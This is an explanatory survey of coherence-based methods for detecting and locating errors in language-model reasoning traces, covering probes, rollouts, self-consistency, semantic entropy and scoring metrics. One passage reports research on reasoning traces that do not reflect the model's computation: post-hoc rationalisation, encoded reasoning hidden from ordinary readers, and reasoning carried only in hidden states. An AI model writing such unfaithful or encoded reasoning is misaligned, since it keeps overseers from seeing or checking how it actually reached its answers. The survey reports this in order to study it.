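# Coherence-based diagnostics for locating reasoning failures in language models

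## Reasoning traces, coherence measures and what it means to locate an error

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Large language models now tackle hard questions by first writing out their working, some of which is wrong. Coherence-based diagnostics are methods for finding these errors without knowing the right answer. They measure disagreement, such as two attempts at the same problem that reach different answers, or a step that conflicts with an earlier one. Because they compare parts of the model's own output, they can be used even on problems that nobody has solved.

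Disagreement is better evidence that an error occurred than of where it occurred. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how models produce their reasoning.

### How a model writes a trace

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe generation as a loop in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. The software splits the question into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network uses these lists to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a special token that ends the response. It usually picks at random, weighted by the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. The same question can therefore produce different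 responses on different runs.

A *trace* is the reasoning a model writes in one attempt at a problem. Researchers first obtained traces by showing models a few worked examples; developers now train models to write them by default. *REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for auditing traces, describes lengths of tens of thousands of tokens, far more than a person can comfortably check by eye. Studies therefore divide a trace into steps, and where one step ends is a matter of convention. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) splits traces at blank lines, then merges neighbouring pieces until every step has at least 400 tokens. In a short arithmetic problem, it is more natural to count each calculation as a step.

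The model's next token depends on its own earlier output as well as on the question, so a wrong number becomes part of the input for every later token. A model may write "wait" and correct itself further on, but the loop never erases text, so the wrong number remains in the input along with the correction.

### Layers and hidden states

Between the tokens that go in and the probabilities that come out sits a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more of them according to the 2025 draft of the same textbook (Jurafsky and Martin (2025)). For each token the network keeps a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. Every layer reads this vector and adds two things to it: information drawn from earlier tokens, through a mechanism named attention, and the result of a further calculation on the vector itself, the feed-forward part. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*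 (2026) writes the update as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. That vector is the token's *hidden state* at layer ℓ. In ordinary use only the last one matters for the output: the network converts it into next-token probabilities. But since all the layers add to one running sum, researchers can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer and read off what the model would have predicted had it stopped there. This trick goes by the name of logit lens, and *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) relies on it to follow a prediction on its way through the network.

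Researchers can also use hidden states to train a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to tell right traces from wrong ones using examples already marked as such. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this with the hidden state of the first step. A *coherence measure* is any score of how well a model's outputs or internal states agree with one another, computed without the right answer. Where someone has enough marked data to train a probe, a coherence measure needs to offer some advantage over the probe to be worth using.

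### One wrong answer, several possible origins

Take a school word problem. A school has 12 boxes of 8 pens. It gives away 15 pens and shares the rest equally among 3 classes. How many pens does each class get? There are 96 pens, 81 remain, and each class gets 27. Now suppose a model writes:

1. 12 × 8 = 98 pens in total.
2. 98 − 15 = 83 pens left.
3. 83 ÷ 3 = 27.67 pens for each class.
4. Rounding to whole pens, each class gets 28.

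Strong current models easily solve sums like this one. An example this small is useful because a reader can check every line.

Deciding that the answer 28 is wrong is *detection*, and naming step 1 as the place where the trace went wrong is *localisation*. Someone with the answer key can detect the error without being able to locate it, because different mistakes lead to 28. A model that multiplies correctly but misreads 15 as 12 writes 96, 84, 28, while one that takes 12 × 8 to be 99 writes 99, 84, 28. A right answer does not guarantee sound steps either. If the model wrote 98 and then also got the subtraction wrong, reaching 81, it would still finish on the correct answer, 27. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue for this reason in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that checking the final answer is not enough.

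In the four-line trace, step 1 is the *first invalid step*, the earliest one that does not follow from the problem and the steps before it. The arithmetic in steps 2 and 3 is correct but uses a wrong number. Most readers would stop at step 3, because no class can receive two thirds of a pen. Step 3 is therefore their *exposure point*, the earliest step at which a checker can see that something is wrong. This point depends on the checker. Anyone who redoes the multiplication catches the error at step 1, while a reader who checks only whether the numbers make sense in the story catches it when the fraction appears. If the trace had 99 in place of 98, there would be no fraction, and that reader would miss the error.

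A checker can therefore easily repair the wrong step. Step 4 contains a new error, because three classes at 28 pens each need 84 pens and the trace has 83 left. A checker who goes to the most obvious inconsistency will fix the rounding and leave the 98 unchanged. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) addresses this problem in its prompt for having a model find its own mistake. The prompt says that a misread problem "can look fine for several follow-on steps" and asks for the originating step, not the symptom.

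Another way to locate the failure in a trace is to find the *unrecoverable step*, after which the model almost never reaches the right answer. Researchers cut the trace after a chosen step and let the model continue from there many times. Each continuation is a *rollout*, and the share of rollouts that reach the right answer estimates how recoverable the trace still was. For example, 8 of 10 rollouts from the bare problem might reach the right answer, 27. After step 1, which contains the error, 5 of 10 might still reach it because some continuations recheck the multiplication. If 3 of 10 succeed after step 3 and none after step 4, the unrecoverable step would be step 4, although the error dates from step 1. A four-line trace can therefore have its first invalid step, exposure point and unrecoverable step in three different places.

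Rollouts also show what kind of failure led to a wrong answer, which can't be determined from the answer alone. Subhnil and colleagues separate problems the model had almost no chance of solving from the start ("capability gaps"), traces from which the right answer stayed within reach to the end ("near misses"), and traces that became unrecoverable partway through. Another attempt may well rescue a near miss but probably won't help with a capability gap. If a single step ruined the trace, it makes sense to go back to just before that step.

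### Five things to compare

Coherence measures differ in what they set side by side. The numbers in the middle column are invented to go with the pens.

| What the measure compares | In the pens problem | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | Of 20 traces, 13 end in 27 and 7 in 28 | Text |
| Related questions | Working back from 28 pens per class, plus the 15, gives 99 pens; 12 boxes of 8 give 96 | Text |
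| Steps of one trace | Step 2 leaves 83 pens, step 4 hands out 84 | Text, or token probabilities to measure hesitation |
| Layers | After "12 × 8 =", a middle layer favours 96 and the last layer 98 | Weights |
| Successive hidden states | The hidden state moves unusually far between two steps | Weights |

Comparing repeated answers is called *self-consistency*. It involves sampling several traces for one problem and treating agreement among their answers as evidence of correctness. Because it compares only final answers, by itself it can detect an error but not locate it. Related questions can do somewhat better if they target intermediate quantities, for instance by asking separately how many pens 12 boxes hold. The other three comparisons score each token or step, so they always point somewhere in the trace, but the step with the most unusual score may be where the consequences of the error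 appeared rather than where the error occurred.

Which of these a user can try often depends on their access to the model. Anyone with a chat window can read the text, but token probabilities are available only if the company running the model returns them. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) took the 200 most probable tokens at each position from models they ran themselves. They could get only 20 from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none from the Claude models at the time of their tests. Reading hidden states requires the weights, the trained numbers that make up the network. Developers of open-weight models publish these, but outsiders cannot compare layers or hidden states in a closed model.

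All five comparisons can miss an error when the model is coherent but wrong. If it writes 98 on every attempt, the agreement among its answers will count in favour of 28. A wrong answer that the model repeats on every sample is called a *self-consistent error*. Something similar happens within the single trace, where steps 2 and 3 agree with step 1 even though its multiplication is wrong. A coherence measure detects that mistake only if the correct product appears somewhere, such as in another sample, the reply to a related question or an earlier layer.

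### Ways in which reasoning goes wrong

How likely such a clash is depends on the kind of failure. Six kinds recur in the research:

- A local slip: one faulty operation in a sound plan, such as 12 × 8 = 98.
- Early commitment to a wrong approach: the model shares out all 96 pens first, then takes 15 from every class, and gets 17.
- A dropped or misread premise: the 15 pens drop out of the working and each class gets 32.
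- Self-contradiction: the trace has 83 pens and hands out 84.
- A problem beyond the model's ability: hardly any attempt reaches the right answer.
- Written reasoning that does not reflect the computation: the model arrives at 28 by some other route, and the steps are for show.

These can overlap, and they differ in kind. Some are faults a reader can point to in the text. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists such faults, including misreadings, ignored evidence, unsupported conclusions, contradictions and arithmetic errors. Zhang and colleagues count contradictions as logical errors and bad arithmetic as formal ones, and they add overthinking, meaning redundant loops that may not harm the answer. Lack of ability, by contrast, shows up only over many attempts. Early commitment is also hard to see in a single text, and Thoria and colleagues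 identify it statistically, from how early in the trace the token probabilities best predict failure. A misread premise in the first line could easily count as a commitment under their definition.

The last item on the list is the biggest problem for locating errors in text. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms of it. In post-hoc rationalisation, the model settles on its answer before or early in the reasoning, then writes steps to fit. In encoded reasoning, the words carry information under a scheme that an ordinary reader cannot follow. In internalised reasoning, the model reasons in its hidden states and the text is filler. If a trace is post-hoc, "step 1" may correctly locate the error in the text without explaining why the model answered 28.

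### Scoring a detector and a localiser

Most detectors give each trace a suspicion score. The usual summary of how well these scores separate wrong traces from right ones is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of models' errors in calling outside software, explains that the AUROC equals the probability that a random wrong case scores higher than a random right one. Suppose two wrong traces score 0.9 and 0.5, and three right traces score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong trace scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right trace, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would give 1.

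Acting on the scores requires a cut-off. *Precision* is the share of flagged traces that are wrong, and *recall* is the share of wrong traces that the detector flags. With the cut-off at 0.4, the detector flags three traces, including both wrong ones, so precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. With the cut-off at 0.8, it flags only one trace, which is wrong, so precision rises to 1 and recall falls to 1/2.

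Precision depends heavily on how common errors are, and AUROC does not depend on it at all. Let x be the share of traces that are wrong, r the recall, and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of right traces that the detector flags. Then

precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

as *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) has it for the task of sorting web pages by language. Consider a detector that outputs only "suspicious" or "fine", catches 90% of wrong traces and flags 10% of right ones. Its AUROC is 0.90 (a tie counts as half a win). Run it on 10,000 traces of which half are wrong, and it raises 4,500 correct alarms and 500 false ones, a precision of 90%. Run it on 10,000 traces of which 1% are wrong, and it raises 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones. Precision is now about 8%, with eleven false alarms for every real error, and the AUROC is still 0.90.

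In error localisation, the target class is rare by definition because each wrong trace has only one first invalid step. In a 50-step trace, that is 2% of the steps. A step-level detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 10% false positive rate would flag the first invalid step in nine out of ten such traces, but it would also flag about five other steps per trace.

Statisticians disagree about whether this makes AUROC a bad measure. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, warns that it neglects precision when one class is rare and can mislead. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that there are no grounds to call it misleading, because it measures how well the scores separate the two groups, not precision. The medical paper seems right on that narrow point, since a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 does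 rank well. But anyone who has to read the flagged traces also needs to know the precision, which cannot be worked out from the AUROC. Thoria and colleagues, whose failure rates range from 5% to 84%, instead chose the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing scores the failure rate on this measure, so a value of 0.30 is good where 5% of traces fail but worse than guessing where 40% do.

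Localisers usually name a single step, so a natural score is how often that step is right or close. Subhnil and colleagues use the *hit rate within two steps*, the share of traces in which the guess is at most two steps from the target. If the targets in three traces are steps 1, 20 and 33 and the guesses are 3, 26 and 32, the hit rate is 2/3. The margin is generous on short traces. In the pens trace every guess except step 4 is a hit, so a method that can only find the exposure point still scores a hit. On a 50-step trace the window covers at most five steps and a random guess succeeds at most one time in ten, but five steps of 400 tokens or more still leave at least 2,000 tokens to read. Random guessing is also too weak a baseline, because Subhnil and colleagues' target is the unrecoverable step, which tends to come late. They therefore compare their probes with a rule that uses only the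 length of the trace and always picks a step the same fraction of the way through. A localiser's hit rate is evidence that it has picked up something from the reasoning itself only if it beats that rule.

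## What can be proved about finding an error from inconsistency

Suppose two runs of a model both conclude that each class gets 27 pens. Neither run checked the other and either could be wrong, so it is not obvious that their agreement is evidence for the answer. Philosophers studied the same problem long before language models existed, using witnesses' reports instead of reasoning traces.

### Why agreement is evidence

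The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the standard answer in 1946, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the debate that followed. Because a false witness could tell any of many stories, several false witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one by chance, whereas truthful witnesses would all tell the same one. If unreliable witnesses independently give the same account, it is therefore probably true, even if nobody would have believed any one of them alone.

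The argument fails if the witnesses colluded. If it still held, "unreliable reporters would be working in the interest of truth" whenever they fixed their stories beforehand, as Lewis put it in a passage quoted in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002). Olsson adds that a slight influence of one witness on another weakens the evidence but doesn't destroy it.

Lewis also thought that each witness needs some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour denied this in 1985, holding that enough agreement among independent witnesses is convincing even if each is worthless individually. Olsson proved that Lewis was right, given the usual definition of independence: someone who already knows whether the claim is true learns nothing more about one report from hearing the other. Bayes's theorem then gives

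odds after both reports = odds before × L₁ × L₂

where L is how many times likelier a witness is to make the report if the claim is true than if it is false. Say the claim starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and each L is 3. One report raises it to 25% and two raise it to 50%. A worthless witness, who would make the report just as readily if it were false, has an L of 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing however many such witnesses agree.

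### Two samples from one model

Two runs of a model do not influence each other, because neither has the other's text as input. But they come from the same network and may be prone to the same mistake. Someone who knows that 28 is wrong and sees one run produce it should expect the next run to produce it too, so the runs are not independent witnesses by Olsson's definition.

For a single problem, it is easy to work out how much this matters. Let p be the chance that one run gets the problem right, and c the chance that two wrong answers coincide. Both runs are right with probability p². Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and a fraction c of those wrong pairs agree. So

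P(correct | two samples agree) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²c)

With p = 0.6 and c = 0.1, this is 0.36 / 0.376, or 0.96. Raising c to 0.77 lowers it to 0.75.

The value of c depends on how the model spreads its wrong answers. If it spreads them evenly over ten possibilities, c is 0.1. On a multiple-choice question with four options, c cannot be lower than 1/3, so at p = 0.6 an answer that two samples agree on has at most a 0.87 probability of being correct. An even spread is unusual. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that one plausible wrong option can attract all the samples. If seven of every eight wrong samples give the same answer, c is about 0.77. More reasoning does not necessarily help, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that wrong answers coincide more often when a model's reasoning mode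 is on.

Agreement between two answers can lower the probability that they are right. It raises that probability only if p is greater than (1 − p)c. At p = 0.6 this always holds. At p = 0.3 it fails once c exceeds 0.43, and with c = 0.77 two matching answers are right only 19% of the time, compared with 30% for a single answer. This is because the model's most common answer to such a problem is wrong, and a match usually means that both runs gave that answer.

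This makes a model's average accuracy a poor guide. Suppose p is 0.9 for half the problems on a test and 0.3 for the rest, with c = 0.77 throughout. The formula gives 0.75 for the average p of 0.6, but the true figure is 0.70 over the whole test and 0.19 on the hard half. Someone without the answer key does not know which half a problem belongs to.

### When the claims differ

Unlike repeated answers to one question, the steps of a trace make different claims. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that no ranking of sets of claims by how well they fit together can guarantee that a higher-ranked set is more likely to be true, if the ranking depends only on how probable the claims are, separately and in combination.

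In their model, each claim comes from its own independent source, and all the sources have the same reliability r. A source with r = 0 is worthless and one with r = 1 never reports a falsehood. (In terms of the witnesses above, r = 1 − 1/L.) Let a₀ be the probability, before any reports, that all the claims are true, a₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. Once the reports are in,

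P(all true) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁(1 − r) + a₂(1 − r)² + …)

Bovens and Hartmann compare two pairs of claims:

| | Both true | One false | Both false | P(all true) if r = 0.9 | P(all true) if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Pair B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

Pair B is more likely than pair A to be true if the sources are good, but less likely if they are mediocre. So whichever pair a measure ranks as more coherent, that pair is less likely to be true at some level of source reliability.

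Pair A started at 20% and the other pair at 10%. If we compare only pairs with equal starting probabilities, their ranking no longer reverses. Larger sets can still swap places even when they start equal. Bovens and Hartmann give two sets of three claims that both start at 5%. At r = 0.9, the first set rises to 65% and the second to 61%, but at r = 0.5 the first rises to 15% and the second to 17%. They suspect that the mistake is to assume that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

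For traces, a score based only on how well the steps fit together may rank two traces correctly if the model is reliable and wrongly if it isn't. The proof also assumes independent sources, which favors coherence. Steps in a trace aren't independent, because the model writes each one with all the earlier ones in its input. Still, the theorem doesn't rule out a useful tendency. In computer simulations by Angere, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one on almost all the established measures.

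### What a contradiction proves

Disagreement between runs proves that there is an error, without any assumption about independence or credibility. If one run answers 27 and another 28, at least one is wrong. With p = 0.6 and c = 0.1, disagreement lowers the chance that a given answer is right from 0.6 to 0.38, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.23.

A contradiction inside a trace also shows that the trace contains a mistake, as when 83 pens are left and 84 are handed out. But a contradiction is symmetric, so it doesn't show which step is wrong. Suppose one trace gives 12 × 8 as 98 in step 1 and 96 in step 4, while another gives 96 in step 1 and 98 in step 4. The error is in step 1 of the first trace and step 4 of the second. A measure that registers only that steps 1 and 4 conflict has the same output for both traces, so no rule based on that output alone can pick the wrong step in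 both.

Breaking the tie requires further information, such as a calculator's result. Asking the model for 12 × 8 several more times and taking the majority answer might also work, but the evidence is then agreement among the model's answers again, and its strength depends on p and c.

### Three locations for one error

In the pens trace from the previous section (12 × 8 = 98, then 83 pens left, then 27.67 per class, then rounding up to 28), the first invalid step, the exposure point and the unrecoverable step could all fall in different places because they depend on different things. The first invalid step depends only on the text and the standard for valid inference. The exposure point also depends on the checker, and the unrecoverable step depends on the model and how researchers sample from it.

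A checker that reads forward and never rejects a valid step cannot stop before the first invalid one, so its exposure point comes at that step or later. The unrecoverable step has no fixed place in this order. If a model opens with a valid but laborious method that it almost never completes without a slip, the trace becomes unrecoverable at a valid step, well before the first invalid one. A model may also make an error, notice it and finish correctly, in which case the trace has an invalid step but no unrecoverable one. Subhnil and colleagues note that even a perfect judge of each step's validity may not find the step where the trace became unrecoverable.

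### Testing a step against the next one

Wang and colleagues proved two theorems about the gap between making an error and exposing it. They start with a checker who reads forward and applies an *incoming test*, which a step passes if the problem and the steps accepted so far support it. They then add an *outgoing test*, which a step passes if it is a sound basis for the step that follows. Write Iᵢ = 1 if step i passes the incoming test and Oᵢ = 1 if it passes the outgoing test, with 0 for a failure. The last step has no successor, so it passes the outgoing test automatically. The two ways of checking stop at

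forward rejection = the smallest i with Iᵢ = 0

structural exposure = the smallest i with Iᵢ = 0 or Oᵢ = 0

If no step qualifies, the value is infinite. The *mismatch set* consists of the steps with Iᵢ = 1 and Oᵢ = 0, which appear consistent with what comes before them but fail to support what comes next.

Structural exposure never comes later than forward rejection and sometimes comes earlier (Theorem 1). It never comes later because it is a minimum over a larger set, and adding candidates to a set cannot raise its minimum. To show that it can come earlier, Wang and colleagues use a trace in which every step passes the incoming test but one fails the outgoing test. The structural checker stops on this trace, while the forward checker never does.

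This result is weaker than it may sound, because the same proof would work for any extra test, even one that flagged steps at random. An earlier alarm is an improvement only if it is closer to the real error.

Theorem 2 is that no rule using only incoming results can always find the structural exposure. The proof compares two traces in which every step passes the incoming test. In the first, step 1 fails the outgoing test, so structural exposure is at step 1. In the second, no step fails either test, so structural exposure is infinite. A rule that uses only incoming results must give the same answer for both traces, so it is wrong about one of them. The theorem is correct, but Wang and colleagues defined structural exposure using the outgoing test, so it does not show that the outgoing test is needed to find the first invalid step.

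How much the theorems matter depends on what "support" means. If a step has support only when it follows from what came before, the first step to fail the incoming test is the first invalid step. A trace that passes every incoming test then contains no invalid step, and any failed outgoing test is a false alarm. A false alarm can occur, for example, when step 5 builds on step 3, not step 4. The outgoing test can help only when the incoming test accepts an invalid step, such as 12 × 8 = 98, because it looks plausible. Real checkers make this kind of mistake, so using the outgoing test is reasonable, but the case for it has to come from experiments.

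In the pens trace, suppose the checker doesn't redo the multiplication but knows that the number of pens must be whole. Steps 1 and 2 pass the incoming test and step 3 fails it because of the fraction, so forward rejection is at step 3. With the outgoing test, the checker also looks at the link from step 2 to step 3 and sees that 83 pens cannot be shared equally among three classes, so structural exposure is at step 2. This is one step closer to the error but doesn't reach it, because 98 − 15 is 83 and the link from step 1 to step 2 therefore passes.

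The failed link also does not show which of its two ends is at fault. The 83 could be wrong, the division could be the wrong operation, or both steps could be sound but use a wrong number from an earlier step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all these possibilities. They use structural exposure as a starting point, and later stages of their full method look for the source of the error.

### When a trace can no longer recover

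The unrecoverable step avoids the question of which statement is at fault, because its definition refers only to whether the model can still succeed. Subhnil and colleagues define the value V_t as the probability that a continuation sampled after step t reaches the right answer. Step 0 is the bare problem. In practice they estimate V_t by the share of rollouts that succeed. For a wrong trace with T steps, the *best reachable value* at step t is the highest value from that step onwards:

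V*_t = max(V_t, V_(t+1), …, V_T)

unrecoverable step = the smallest t with V*_t ≤ 0.1

If the smallest t is 0, the problem was a capability gap, and if V*_t never falls to 0.1, the trace was a near miss. The threshold allows for a fluke, so one success in 16 rollouts (a rate of 0.0625) still counts as unrecoverable, but one in eight (0.125) does not.

Suppose four rollouts from each point in a wrong pens trace give these rates:

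| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout rate | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reachable value | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The best reachable value first falls to 0.1 or below at step 3, so that is the unrecoverable step. Subhnil and colleagues prove as a lemma that the unrecoverable step is the one right after the last step whose rate is above the threshold. An earlier rule by Setlur and colleagues picks the first step with the lowest value, which here is step 1. But half the rollouts from step 2 succeeded, so the trace was clearly still recoverable at step 1. In real data, Subhnil and colleagues found that the two rules agreed on only about 15% of the traces with an unrecoverable step from their smaller model, and 13% from the larger one.

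Small samples cause much of this trouble. If the true chance of success after step 1 were 0.3, four rollouts would all fail 24% of the time. A rule that looks for the first lowest value can therefore pick the wrong step because of a single unlucky zero. Taking the maximum over later steps protects against this but can cause the opposite error. Suppose a trace is lost, with only a 5% chance of success at each of the next ten points tested, and a researcher runs eight rollouts from each. There is a 98% chance that at least one of the 80 rollouts succeeds. That success gives its point a rate of at least 0.125, so the rule places the unrecoverable step after that point.

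The definition also makes the result specific to one model. Another model that rechecked its multiplications more often could recover from step 3 of the same text. And a rollout counts as a success if its final answer is right, even if its reasoning is bad.

### What a method can know before the trace ends

Rollouts take a lot of compute, so it would be useful to identify the unrecoverable step from the model's hidden states instead. Subhnil and colleagues prove two propositions about what such a method could learn.

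Proposition 1 concerns a probe that learns from final answers alone. Every step of a trace gets the same label, 1 if the trace ended correctly and 0 if it did not, and the probe learns to predict that label from the hidden states so far. Its expected training loss is lowest when it outputs the true probability of a correct ending. If 30 of 100 traces with identical hidden states up to some step end correctly, the ideal output there is 0.3. With unlimited data, the probe learns the average V_t of all the partial traces that share those hidden states. This average equals V_t itself if the hidden states retain everything in the text so far that is relevant to the outcome, but Subhnil and colleagues did not test whether they do.

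So a probe can, in principle, learn the chance of success at every step from labels that contain no information about individual steps. But the unrecoverable step depends on V*_t, which also depends on the values at later steps, and the model has not yet written those steps.

Proposition 2 addresses that gap. Among wrong traces, the text up to step t determines V*_t if and only if V*_t is the same for every possible continuation. Imagine two wrong traces with identical first two steps, after which the chance of success is 0.5. In one, the model builds on the 98 in step 3, and every later value is 0. In the other, the model questions the 98 in step 3, the chance of success rises to 0.8, and the model then abandons the correction. V*₂ is 0.5 in the first trace and 0.8 in the second. No probe at step 2 can return the right value for both, however it is trained, because the network computes its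 hidden states from the text so far, which is identical in the two traces. The same is true of a coherence measure applied at step 2. Extra rollouts from that point would not help either, because they sample other possible continuations, not the one this trace will take.

The proposition applies only where possible futures differ in this way. Uncertainty about the final answer is not enough. If every possible next step left the chance of success at 0.5 until the model picked its answer, the outcome would be uncertain, but V*_t would be 0.5 on every path and a probe could in principle recover it. Subhnil and colleagues did not measure how much V*_t varies in real traces.

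Subhnil and colleagues therefore warn that Proposition 2 does not explain their experimental results, in which no single probe located the unrecoverable step better than a rule based on trace length. Proposition 2 covers only unfinished traces, but one of the probes was trained specifically to identify the step from the whole finished trace. The sequence of values in a finished trace determines the unrecoverable step exactly, by the same lemma that gives the shortcut above. They think a more likely cause is noise in the labels, which came from only 4 to 16 rollouts at every second step.

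## Repeated sampling: when agreement signals a right answer and when it misleads

By the formula in the previous section, agreement between samples is good evidence that an answer is right if the model is usually right and its wrong answers rarely coincide. Researchers have measured both rates on many models, and the results depend heavily on the model and the kind of question.

### From counting votes to measuring scatter

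Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced self-consistency as a way to get better answers. They sampled 40 reasoning traces per problem and returned the most common final answer, because they expected different lines of sound reasoning to reach the same answer and mistakes to produce a variety of answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%, and five or ten samples usually gave most of the gain. Accuracy was higher when more of the samples agreed with the winning answer, so they suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty, which means the method can also be used to flag possible errors.

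Counting votes requires answers that either match or don't, which is a problem for free text. Semantic entropy gets around this by grouping answers by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it more widely. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
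2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model usually makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the clusters, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of samples in cluster k.

In the standard version, pₖ also depends on the probability the model assigned to each wording. The version above needs only the text, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it works about as well.

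Suppose a model answers the pens problem ten times. Six samples give 27 (the right answer), three give 28 and one gives 17. Then

semantic entropy = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. Answers are clustered by meaning because "27", "27 pens each" and "twenty-seven per class" are different strings. If the model worded all ten answers differently, an entropy over exact strings would be 2.30 even though six of them mean the same thing. Semantic entropy measures how scattered the answers are, regardless of which one is right. It would still be 0.90 if six samples had given 28 and three had given 27.

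In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for both an entropy measure that ignored meaning and a simple probe. Clustering caused some false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others, the method put the answers in different clusters and flagged a correct answer.

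Farquhar and colleagues claimed to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that another random draw might give a different answer. They said the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. They believed that arbitrary errors were a main category at the time, and much of the later research examines what share of errors are consistent instead.

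### Agreement on hard questions

For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 samples from 53 participants in a graduate course, who drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rank correlation between agreement and the majority answer being right was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

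Agreement was most misleading for the largest model, GPT-4.1. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of the GPQA cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate overall, but its samples agreed more often. The participants hadn't recorded exact model versions, so Ding reran 48 questions with fixed versions. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more often, and the two models were equally accurate.

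Some of this agreement reflected a preference for certain option letters rather than the scientific content of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content under every ordering for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for only 35%. Both models avoided option D whatever it contained. This preference produces agreement when every sample uses the same option order, so shuffling the options between samples is a sensible precaution.

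Voting can make a right answer less likely on such questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 samples per GPQA question from two small models. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer, compared with taking a single sample, on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

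Both can happen because the losses were more common but the gains were larger. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over 64 samples is almost never right, a loss of almost 30 points compared with a single sample. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the vote is nearly always right, a gain of almost 60 points.

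Bahuguna then tried using agreement to decide when to vote. The rule drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over 64 samples. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of always voting over 64, and Qwen needed only about 40 samples per question. Ding likewise found that stopping once a consensus formed used 60% fewer samples without reducing accuracy. Agreement is therefore useful for deciding how long to keep sampling, even when it is a poor reason to trust the answer.

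On questions where at least 75% of samples agreed, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Llama did slightly better, at 30.4%, on the questions where its samples agreed least. Llama's high-agreement group had 35 questions, so this reversal could be noise, but a real reversal would not be surprising. If a model gets a question right 27% of the time, a match between two samples makes their answer less likely to be right than a single sample's once two wrong answers match more than about 38% of the time.

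Lucky guesses also limit what any detector can do on multiple-choice tests. Althoubi derives a ceiling by supposing that a model knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest. With accuracy a and a chance g of guessing right,

K = (a − g) / (1 − g)

highest possible AUROC = K/a + ½ × (1 − K)g/a

A perfect detector would rank every answer the model knew above every error, but it could not tell lucky guesses from wrong ones, so those comparisons count as ties. Google's Gemma-3-12B has an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA, where the chance of guessing correctly (g) is 0.25. The share of questions it knows (K) is therefore 0.18, and 53% of its right answers are lucky guesses. This limits a perfect detector to an AUROC of 0.735, while agreement between samples reached 0.605.

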